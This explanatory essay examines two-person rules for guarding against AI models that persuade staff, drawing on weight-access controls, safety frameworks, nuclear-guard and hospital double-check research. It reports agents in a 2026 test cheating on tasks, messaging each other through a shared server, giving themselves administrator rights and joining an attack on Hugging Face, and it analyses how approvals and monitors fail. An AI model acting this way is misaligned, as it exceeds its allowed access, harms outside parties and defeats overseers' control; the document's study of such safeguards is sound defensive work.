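Pair prompting is only a proposal, but AI developers already require a second person for some other tasks. Their clearest published rule covers access to model weights. They also have less exact rules that involve more than one person in changing sensitive code and releasing models.

### Opening the model weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs the model's weights must log in with a physical security key, a small device that helps prove who they are. They must also give a reason for the request, and a second person must approve it in real time. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

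A thief would need an employee's password, the key and someone else's approval to get access to the weights. Without the time limit, an employee who needed the weights for a single job could keep access for years. The limit also means security staff have fewer people to watch at any moment.

Anthropic also restricts how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take almost 12 days, and two employees who had agreed to steal them would have to go unnoticed for that long. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

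Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats that these safeguards had to withstand. It defined them as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. A researcher whom a model had persuaded would count as sophisticated if their job allowed them to ask for the weights. They would still need a second person's approval, but Anthropic did not claim that this would be enough to stop them. The company planned to strengthen these protections for more dangerous models, so its practice may have changed since 2025.

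### Why one person's access is a risk

Anthropic discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published at RAND the following year by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, describes ways an attacker might steal weights and sets out five levels of security. According to its newsletter, RAND urged companies to take immediate steps that included cutting the number of people authorized to access the weights, running programs against insider threats, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks.

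A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters and what a second approval adds. Suppose each authorized employee has an independent 0.1% chance per year of becoming willing to hand over the weights, through greed, threats or deception. Suppose also that any two authorized employees can approve each other's requests.

| Employees with access | Yearly chance of a theft if one can act alone | Yearly chance if two must agree |
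|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |

With 100 employees, requiring a second approval cuts the risk about twentyfold. Reducing the staff to ten and requiring two approvals cuts it far more than either step alone. But the employees' chances would not be independent if the same AI system talked to all of them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aligns its security levels with RAND's. Its description of level 3 includes possible measures to prevent "unilateral access", as two-party authorization does. However, the framework sets out goals and examples, and does not describe a procedure like Anthropic's.

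Controls on access to model weights do not protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and no approval system can prevent employees from discussing these in private. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation.

### Changing code and releasing models

Anyone who can rewrite the software that enforces an approval can get around the approval. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews of some changes to the code repositories that hold its weights and security systems. Every change has a digital signature that shows who made it, and a designated team is responsible for the most important parts of the repositories.

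Claude helps with these reviews, mainly for routine changes to less sensitive files. This saves time, but if Claude also wrote the change, it could miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026.

A committee usually decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind can release a model that has reached one of the danger thresholds in its safety framework to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. For the most serious thresholds, that group also reviews a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Some high-risk uses inside the company need the same approval.

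OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, assesses models and their safeguards and advises the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a hacking incident. Neither company specifies that two named people must approve a release.

A committee can have more knowledge than a pair, and its members don't need to talk to the model. But like the colleagues of niplav's whisperers, they rely partly on reports from staff the model may have won over.

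### Talking to an unreleased model

The safeguards Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe in these documents include no rule against an employee talking alone to an unreleased model or one without safeguards. A company might have such a rule without publishing it, since companies keep many security procedures private.

A two-person requirement matters most for "helpful-only" models, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. Transformer notes that researchers often use them to test what a model can do. A helpful-only model is more likely to assist an employee who wants to do something dangerous, though it is not necessarily more manipulative.

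American state laws let AI companies decide whether to require two people. California's law and a similar one in New York require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the laws set no minimum standard for those practices. A developer could comply by publishing a plan that lets people test models alone.

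### Manipulation in the safety frameworks

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a possible source of severe harm. It announced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in the April 2026 version of its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably cause severe additional harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation is young.

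Google DeepMind runs experiments on people to test how well its models can manipulate them. In the design described in Google DeepMind (2026), researchers measure participants' attitudes and then randomly assign them to interact with no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model that steers them without explicit instructions. The researchers then measure attitudes again and check whether behavior has changed. They study both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

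The threshold concerns misuse, in which someone uses the model to manipulate others. Google DeepMind requires safeguards on a model's behavior against such misuse only when outside users get access to the model. It considers background checks and access limits sufficient against misuse by its own staff. But background checks would probably miss an honest employee whom the model had deceived.

A different threshold in the framework is more relevant to the manipulation of staff. It applies when a model's situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and if necessary adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Persuading a tester would be one way to undermine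 human control, so this threshold could cover it. But the framework does not discuss the manipulation of staff or give employees any protection designed for it.

The recommended security levels also fit this danger poorly. For a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind recommends level 2+, whose possible measures include insider-risk teams and background checks. Measures to prevent one person from gaining access alone appear only at level 3, which it recommends for models that have substantially accelerated AI development. A model that can persuade an employee to act against the company could therefore have weaker protection against that employee than a less persuasive model that is good at AI research.

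Google DeepMind justifies the lower security level by arguing that large-scale manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. This argument is reasonable for propaganda, but much less so for an employee who could copy the weights in one night. However, the recommendations are minimums, and the company notes that its actual security may often be stricter.

Anthropic adopted its 2025 safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. The access controls on the model's weights would also hinder a manipulated employee, because they apply regardless of why someone wants access.

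### Approving an action and keeping someone company

Even if the model has convinced the researcher that it needs the second server, two-party authorization can still block access to it. An approver who has not spent hours with the model can ask for evidence before agreeing.

A colleague who takes part in the conversation might prevent the persuasion. They could also protect the researcher from harms such as growing distress or a false belief like Brooks's, which an approver would learn of only if they led to a request.

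The approval fails if the researcher persuades the approver. In the example of 100 employees, if a corrupted or deceived employee could talk an honest approver into agreeing 30% of the time, the yearly risk of a theft would rise from 0.46% to about 3%. If the approver always agreed, the risk would be 9.5%, the same as with no second approval.

A written justification is a weak defense against this, because the researcher might paste in the model's own explanation to save time. Approvers who see dozens of honest requests a week may also stop reading them closely. Anthropic's system records a reason for each request, but its published description does not explain how the approver should check whether it is true.

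Approval rules also don't cover actions that need no approval. Few companies could require two people to approve every email, test result or comment at a meeting, and an employee persuaded by a model could help it through any of these. Having a second person present when an employee talks to the model covers more of what the employee does, but it takes much more staff time.

### When 1,200 agents talk to one another

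In July 2026, AI systems at OpenAI influenced one another on a large scale, with no employee taking part in their conversations. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an AI agent to break into software through a known flaw. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

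METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. All the agents could install software through a shared server, where they found they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

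The messages strongly influenced the agents that read them. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would produce information for the rest. One such message ended "please honor commit". Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined partly because they expected it to help the group and partly out of a general tendency to help other agents.

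METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyze them, though these were often unreliable. The totals are therefore approximate, but they are far more than any group of people could have followed in real time. A rule requiring two people in every conversation with a model would not have applied, because no person was in these conversations. Two-party authorization would have helped only where the agents in the transcripts had to ask for access. According to OpenAI, those agents had used a software flaw in late June to give themselves administrator rights on an earlier version of the shared server without needing anyone's approval.

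People could still have intervened before the test began. On July 5, OpenAI staff investigating a failure of the shared server noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They rebuilt the server the next day, and by July 8 agents were using the new one as a message board. If the launch had required approval from someone who knew about the incident, that person would have had good reason to ask whether the agents could still reach one another. Approving the launch would also have been manageable for two people, unlike reading 70,000 messages.

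OpenAI's response relies mainly on stronger isolation and automatic monitoring. Software examines the agents' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it made that estimate already knowing what to look for, and a different kind of attack might be harder to recognize.

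The 30-minute rule requires staff to stop the work unless they can rule out a problem. This is an advantage over two-party authorization, under which a persuasive reason can get an action through. OpenAI does not specify how many people must agree that an alert is false. Requiring two people would make it harder for one tired or persuaded employee to dismiss a real warning.

### The standards due in January 2027

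Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 and agreed to adopt common kinds of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among its subjects.

On December 3, officials and company representatives set dates for some of this work. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent committee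 of their boards review compliance by then.

Those January dates were still eight weeks away when Stan (2026) reported on them on December 6, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The White House's summary of the controls covers what models can access, which is more relevant to the July incident than to a persuaded employee. It does not mention requiring a second person to open the weights or to talk to a new model. The companies could add two-party authorization to their standards fairly easily, since Anthropic already uses it, and an auditor could check the approval records. A rule about conversations would be harder to audit, because a chat log with one employee's name on it does not show who else was in the room.

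## When two people are a real check and when they fail together

A second person can prevent a dangerous act only if they see it coming, understand that it is wrong and have the power to stop it. Few of the second people at missile bases, in laboratories and in chatbot conversations have met all three conditions.

| Second person | What they could see | What they understood | What they could stop |
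|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch officer | The order, the codes and the other officer's actions | The whole procedure | The crew's launch command |
| Daghlian's guard | Nothing, because he was facing away | None of the physics | Nothing |
| Slotin's onlookers | Parts of the demonstration | Most knew enough to object | The demonstration, until the screwdriver slipped |
| Partner in a maximum-containment laboratory | A collapse or a torn suit | Emergency procedures, but perhaps not the experiment | Little, though they could start a rescue |
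| Brooks's friend Louis | What Brooks sent him | Not the mathematics | Nothing, unless he could persuade Brooks |
| Approver for Anthropic's model weights | The request and the stated reason | Depends on the approver | Access to the weights |
| Approver in pair prompting | Every reply from the model | Probably little of the engineering | Any reply |

The missile officer is the closest to a complete check, because a written procedure defines a wrong act and neither officer can send a launch command alone. Someone who judges a model's argument has to understand the work, but in the AI cases the people who understood it rarely had the power to refuse. Lemoine's collaborator, for instance, took part in the conversations with LaMDA but had no known duty to stop anything.

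### When both must agree

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of persuading each of two people to break a rule, and persuading one doesn't change its chance of persuading the other. As with the AI-box guards, the risk falls to 1% if the action requires both people and rises to 19% if either can act alone. The 10% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure.

A company could accidentally create the worse arrangement by adding a colleague to the late-night test with the same permissions as the researcher. Either person could then open the second server alone, so the model could gain access through either one.

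Requiring both people to agree also blocks more good requests. If each person wrongly refuses 5% of them, independently of the other, the pair blocks 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

### When one argument persuades both

Two people who read the same explanation, work for the same manager and want to go home at the same time are unlikely to fail independently. Engineers have long had this problem with backup equipment. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, noted that people generally found it hard to assess how much shared failures reduced the reliability of safety systems.

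A simple way to include a common cause is to assume that a share β of each person's risk comes from something that affects both at once. The rest of the risk is independent. The chance that both give in is then approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.10 and β = 0.2, the remaining risk is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%, and three-quarters of it comes from the common cause. The table shows what happens when β or the number of people changes, assuming everyone must agree and wrongful refusals remain independent.

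| Who must agree | Share of risk in common (β) | Chance that all give in | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 10% | 5% |
| Two people | 0 | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two people | 0.1 | 1.8% | 9.75% |
| Two people | 0.2 | 2.6% | 9.75% |
| Two people | 0.5 | 5.3% | 9.75% |
| Three people | 0.2 | 2.1% | 14.3% |

Halving the risk that both people fail for the same reason gives more protection than adding a third person, and it blocks fewer good requests. If all of the risk is shared, the second person adds no protection and still causes extra refusals.

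The size of β depends on why people fail. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, considered what happens when the same observer searches the same picture twice. A second look will often find a missed target if the miss was a random lapse, but probably not if something about the picture caused it. They found that most misses in such searches were random, which is encouraging for slips such as a mistyped server name. A persuasive argument can mislead both people in the same way, so β is probably higher for persuasion than for typing errors.

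Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and β is 0.2. Among a million requests, a second approver would prevent about 74 wrong approvals and cause about 47,000 extra wrongful refusals, or roughly 645 for each wrong approval prevented. If every wrongful refusal delayed someone by a week, preventing one wrong approval would cause more than 12 years of delay in total. That much delay might be well worth accepting to protect the model weights, but it would be unreasonable for an ordinary test file.

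### Sagan's three ways for extra guards to backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. His three reasons were common-mode errors, shirking and overcompensation.

A common-mode error, also called a common-cause failure, is a fault that makes all the components fail. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains Sagan's example of an airliner on which each extra engine is a backup for the others but could also catch fire and bring down the plane. An extra guard may likewise be a thief. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Sagan and Matthew Bunn, who also studies nuclear security, cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

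Two honest people at one screen may both miss the same problem. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose backup hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Two operators likewise depend on one screen. If the model's explanation leaves out what is on the second server, neither operator can learn it by reading the explanation more carefully.

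Shirking means making less effort because someone else is also responsible. Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Each reviewer could assume that the others had checked.

Experiments on people who monitor machines come closer to the situation of two operators. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants checked an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who shared the task and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures. Even with both partners' results combined, the team did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as they would have alone, and having a partner helped.

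Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flight in *Automation*, a report for NASA. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right, but on average they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference. The partner also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, much as a colleague at an AI company might be doing their own work at the same time.

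Training helped more than adding a second person did. Participants whom Skitka had warned against relying too heavily on such aids followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The warning did not help them notice events the aid failed to announce. Two operators who know that a model may mislead them may therefore question its claims but still miss what it leaves out.

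Overcompensation means taking more risks because a safeguard makes the system seem safer. Norman's example is people driving faster once their cars have seat belts. A manager who has put two people at the screen may allow more tests. In the example with β = 0.2, the pair reduces the risk per test from 10% to 2.6%. If the company then runs four times as many tests, it should expect slightly more failures than before.

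### How much of Sagan's warning applies to a pair

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there was no public data on the strength of the effects Sagan described. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that it reaches zero with six guards. But if the guards succeed or fail independently, two guards who are each 60% effective give 84% protection, so even this pessimistic illustration supports adding a second guard. Three guards, each 45% effective, give slightly less protection than two, about 83%.

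Bunn also showed how sensitive the result was to the assumptions. If each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points, protection rises well above the peak in Sagan's version and never collapses. Bunn added that a larger force may have enough people for a two-person rule in the first place. (Russian guards of nuclear weapons, he reported, use a three-person rule.)

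Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force. Only infiltration by insiders made security decline after it began to improve. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the sites with so little margin that infiltration could easily cause one. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. For instance, shirking could never reduce a guard's effectiveness below 55% in the simulation, so doubling the force always produced some gain.

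For an AI company, a shared cause of error is probably the most serious of Sagan's problems. Managers can reduce shirking by giving each person a distinct task and feedback, but they will have more trouble finding two qualified people who do not read the same explanations, share the same deadline or already trust the model.

### What hospitals have learned from double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially if the medicine is dangerous or the patient is a child. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies. Ten were observational, two were randomized trials in hospitals and one was a randomized trial with a simulated patient. Nurses followed the double-checking rule for 52% to 97% of doses.

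Only three of the studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double checks, one found no significant difference and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. None measured harm to patients. The review concluded that there was not enough evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm.

The individual trials give some evidence that a second nurse helps. The largest covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients, where errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. But it relied on charts and incident reports, which miss many errors, and errors became rarer on all the wards during the study. In the simulated trial, researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. Of those assigned a double check, 33% caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those assigned a single check. For a wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%.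 The trial was small, and the two groups handled different medicines, so these differences may exaggerate the benefit.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. They called a check independent if the second nurse worked out the answer without hearing the first nurse's, and primed if the first nurse shared information that might influence the second, such as "This is five milligrams, can you check it?"

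The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent one for 1.0% (36 doses). The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. The odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one, but the uncertainty range was 0.65 to 1.21, so the study found no clear benefit. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

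Nurses chose to involve a second nurse for about a quarter of the doses where the rule did not require one. The odds of an error for those doses were 0.71 times the odds with a single check, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have chosen to ask for help. More careful nurses may also ask more often, and an observational study cannot separate these explanations. Only 36 of the required checks were independent, so the study also provides very little evidence about how well an independent check works.

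Priming has understandable causes. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that a rule requiring two signatures had produced primed checks that were "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and often knew both the patient and the medicine. One told the researchers that if a dose had been right on Wednesday, it was still right today.

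A newer trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), tested independent checks directly, using simulated patients. The checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help nurses early in their careers, and they took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. The trial suggests that independence is not much use to someone who lacks the knowledge to recognize an error.

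### The evidence outside hospitals

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) covers nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology. Two people were no better than one at detecting errors in any of them. Most of the studies were only of fair quality, and four used tasks such as proofreading, so they do not prove that a second person is useless. But they shift the burden of proof to anyone who assumes that two people will find more errors than one.

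How the pair works seems to affect its accuracy. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyze it critically.

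In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepted that good studies were scarce but argued that this was no reason to abandon double checks. That argument is reasonable for a few dangerous medicines but weaker for a rule that covers every dose, because the checks take time that nurses could spend on other safety work.

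All these studies concern honest mistakes. Unlike a wrong dose, a request from an AI system can come with a tailored explanation of why it is right. The hospital studies are therefore better evidence on whether a second person would notice that the researcher has named the wrong server than on whether that person would resist a good argument for opening it.

### Making the second check independent

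An approver who reads the researcher's request first is primed by it. A company could instead give the approver a plain description of the fault and ask which systems the test should need. The approver would write down an answer before seeing the request. If the second server was not on the approver's list, the researcher would have to explain the difference using evidence that did not come from the model. This would take longer, but the approver would have their own opinion to defend.

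The two people need separate sources of information more than they need to be physically apart. niplav's proposal to keep the partners apart prevents them from influencing each other, but both still read the model's replies. An approver with the server's records and the test plan has information that the model did not write. But if both people ask the same AI model to summarize those records, they again share a common cause of failure.

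Different backgrounds help if they give people different reasons to object. An engineer who maintains the server may know what a request would expose, while a researcher knows whether the test really needs it. The two should also report to different managers where possible, so that one missed deadline does not put pressure on both. The nursing trial is a reason not to choose people whose backgrounds are too far apart, because someone from outside the field still has to know enough to notice a mistake.

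Rotation prevents two colleagues from gradually forming the same opinion of a model, but it exposes more people to the model. Suppose a company rotates ten people through every possible pairing, and each has an independent 10% chance of being won over during the year. There is a 26% chance that the model wins over at least two of them, in which case the schedule will eventually pair two who have been won over. With one fixed pair, the chance that both are won over is 1%. The real difference would be smaller, because sharing the work among ten people should lower each person's exposure, and because the members of a fixed pair become more likely to be won over together as their opinions converge. A small pool whose members cannot choose their partners is a sensible compromise.

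The second person must also be able to contradict the first. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. The people watching Slotin knew enough to object but kept quiet. Giving both people the same job title will not solve this if one writes the other's performance review or is the acknowledged expert on the model. A company could let the less senior person record a verdict first.

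Either person should also have the right to stop the work without first convincing the others, as Los Alamos crews did. Letting either person refuse means that some good requests will be blocked, 9.75% of them in the example pair, and managers who punish every mistaken refusal will soon lose the protection.

Refusal records can also show when a check has become a formality. If careful approvers normally refuse 5% of good requests, each has only a 0.6% chance of approving 100 good requests in a row. An approver with such a record may have received unusually clear requests, but someone should review a sample of them.

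Drills test whether the pair would catch a bad request. Bunn recommends that people outside the guard force design its drills, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the possibility that they are shirking. He also warns that people may work harder when they know they are being tested. An AI company could therefore mix fake bad requests into the ordinary ones and tell each person privately which ones they missed. The experiments on monitoring suggest that this individual feedback would also reduce shirking.

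Good results in drills would still leave considerable doubt. If a pair rejected all 20 planted requests, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The pair would have to reject about 100 without a failure to show with reasonable confidence that the rate was below 3%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of deception that the drill writers had thought of.

These measures take time, and staff will evade them if they take too long. Norman calls this the problem of the dedicated worker, who props open a locked door because it gets in the way of the job. Zhao and colleagues, who reviewed 14 studies, found that nurses skipped double checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and a lack of available colleagues. They recommend reserving the requirement for higher-risk situations and having enough staff to make it practical. An AI company that requires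 a second approval overnight has to have someone on shift who can give it.

### When another safeguard does more

When the operator can do the job with less access, limiting that access, as niplav proposes for whisperers, is better than adding a second person. Even if both people in the session fail for the same reason, neither can then carry out the forbidden action. But somebody in the company still controls the permissions, and a second approval is most useful for changes to them.

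Shorter exchanges reduce the risk for both a lone operator and a pair. In the example, a lone operator's risk would have to fall from 10% to 2.6% to match a pair's. Hackenburg and colleagues' limits on speed and length reduced the AI's effect on opinions by only about a quarter. If similar limits reduced each operator's risk by a quarter, a lone operator would still have a 7.5% chance of giving in, while the pair's risk would fall to 1.9%. A change in opinion scores does not translate directly into a change in rule-breaking, but the comparison suggests combining such limits with a second person for dangerous decisions. For routine conversations, the limits alone may be enough, and they avoid the cost of a second salary.

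Automated testing is better when a computer can compare an action with a known right answer. One study that Koyama and colleagues reviewed covered 12 rural hospitals. Nine of 10 errors reached the patient when nurses used double checks, compared with 16 of 23 with single checks and four of 12 with bar-code scanning. The numbers are too small to rank the methods with confidence, but boredom and deference to a senior colleague don't affect a scanner. A program could likewise reject any request for a server that is not on the approved list, leaving people to judge requests that require interpretation.

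Testing a model automatically before people talk to it also spares them its most obvious faults, but a reassuring result may make them less careful. Gizmodo reported on an experiment in which people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards. A company could reduce this effect by withholding favorable test results until operators have recorded their own assessment, while still warning them about known dangers.

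A second person has the clearest advantage when nobody can list the wrong acts in advance, or when the operator is in trouble. Allan Brooks had no special access that anyone could take away, and he was skipping meals and losing sleep. An operator like this needs a colleague who sees them regularly, can tell that they have changed and has the authority to send them home. It would be better if this colleague did not also approve the operator's requests, because a tired operator who needs approval has a reason to hide how they feel.
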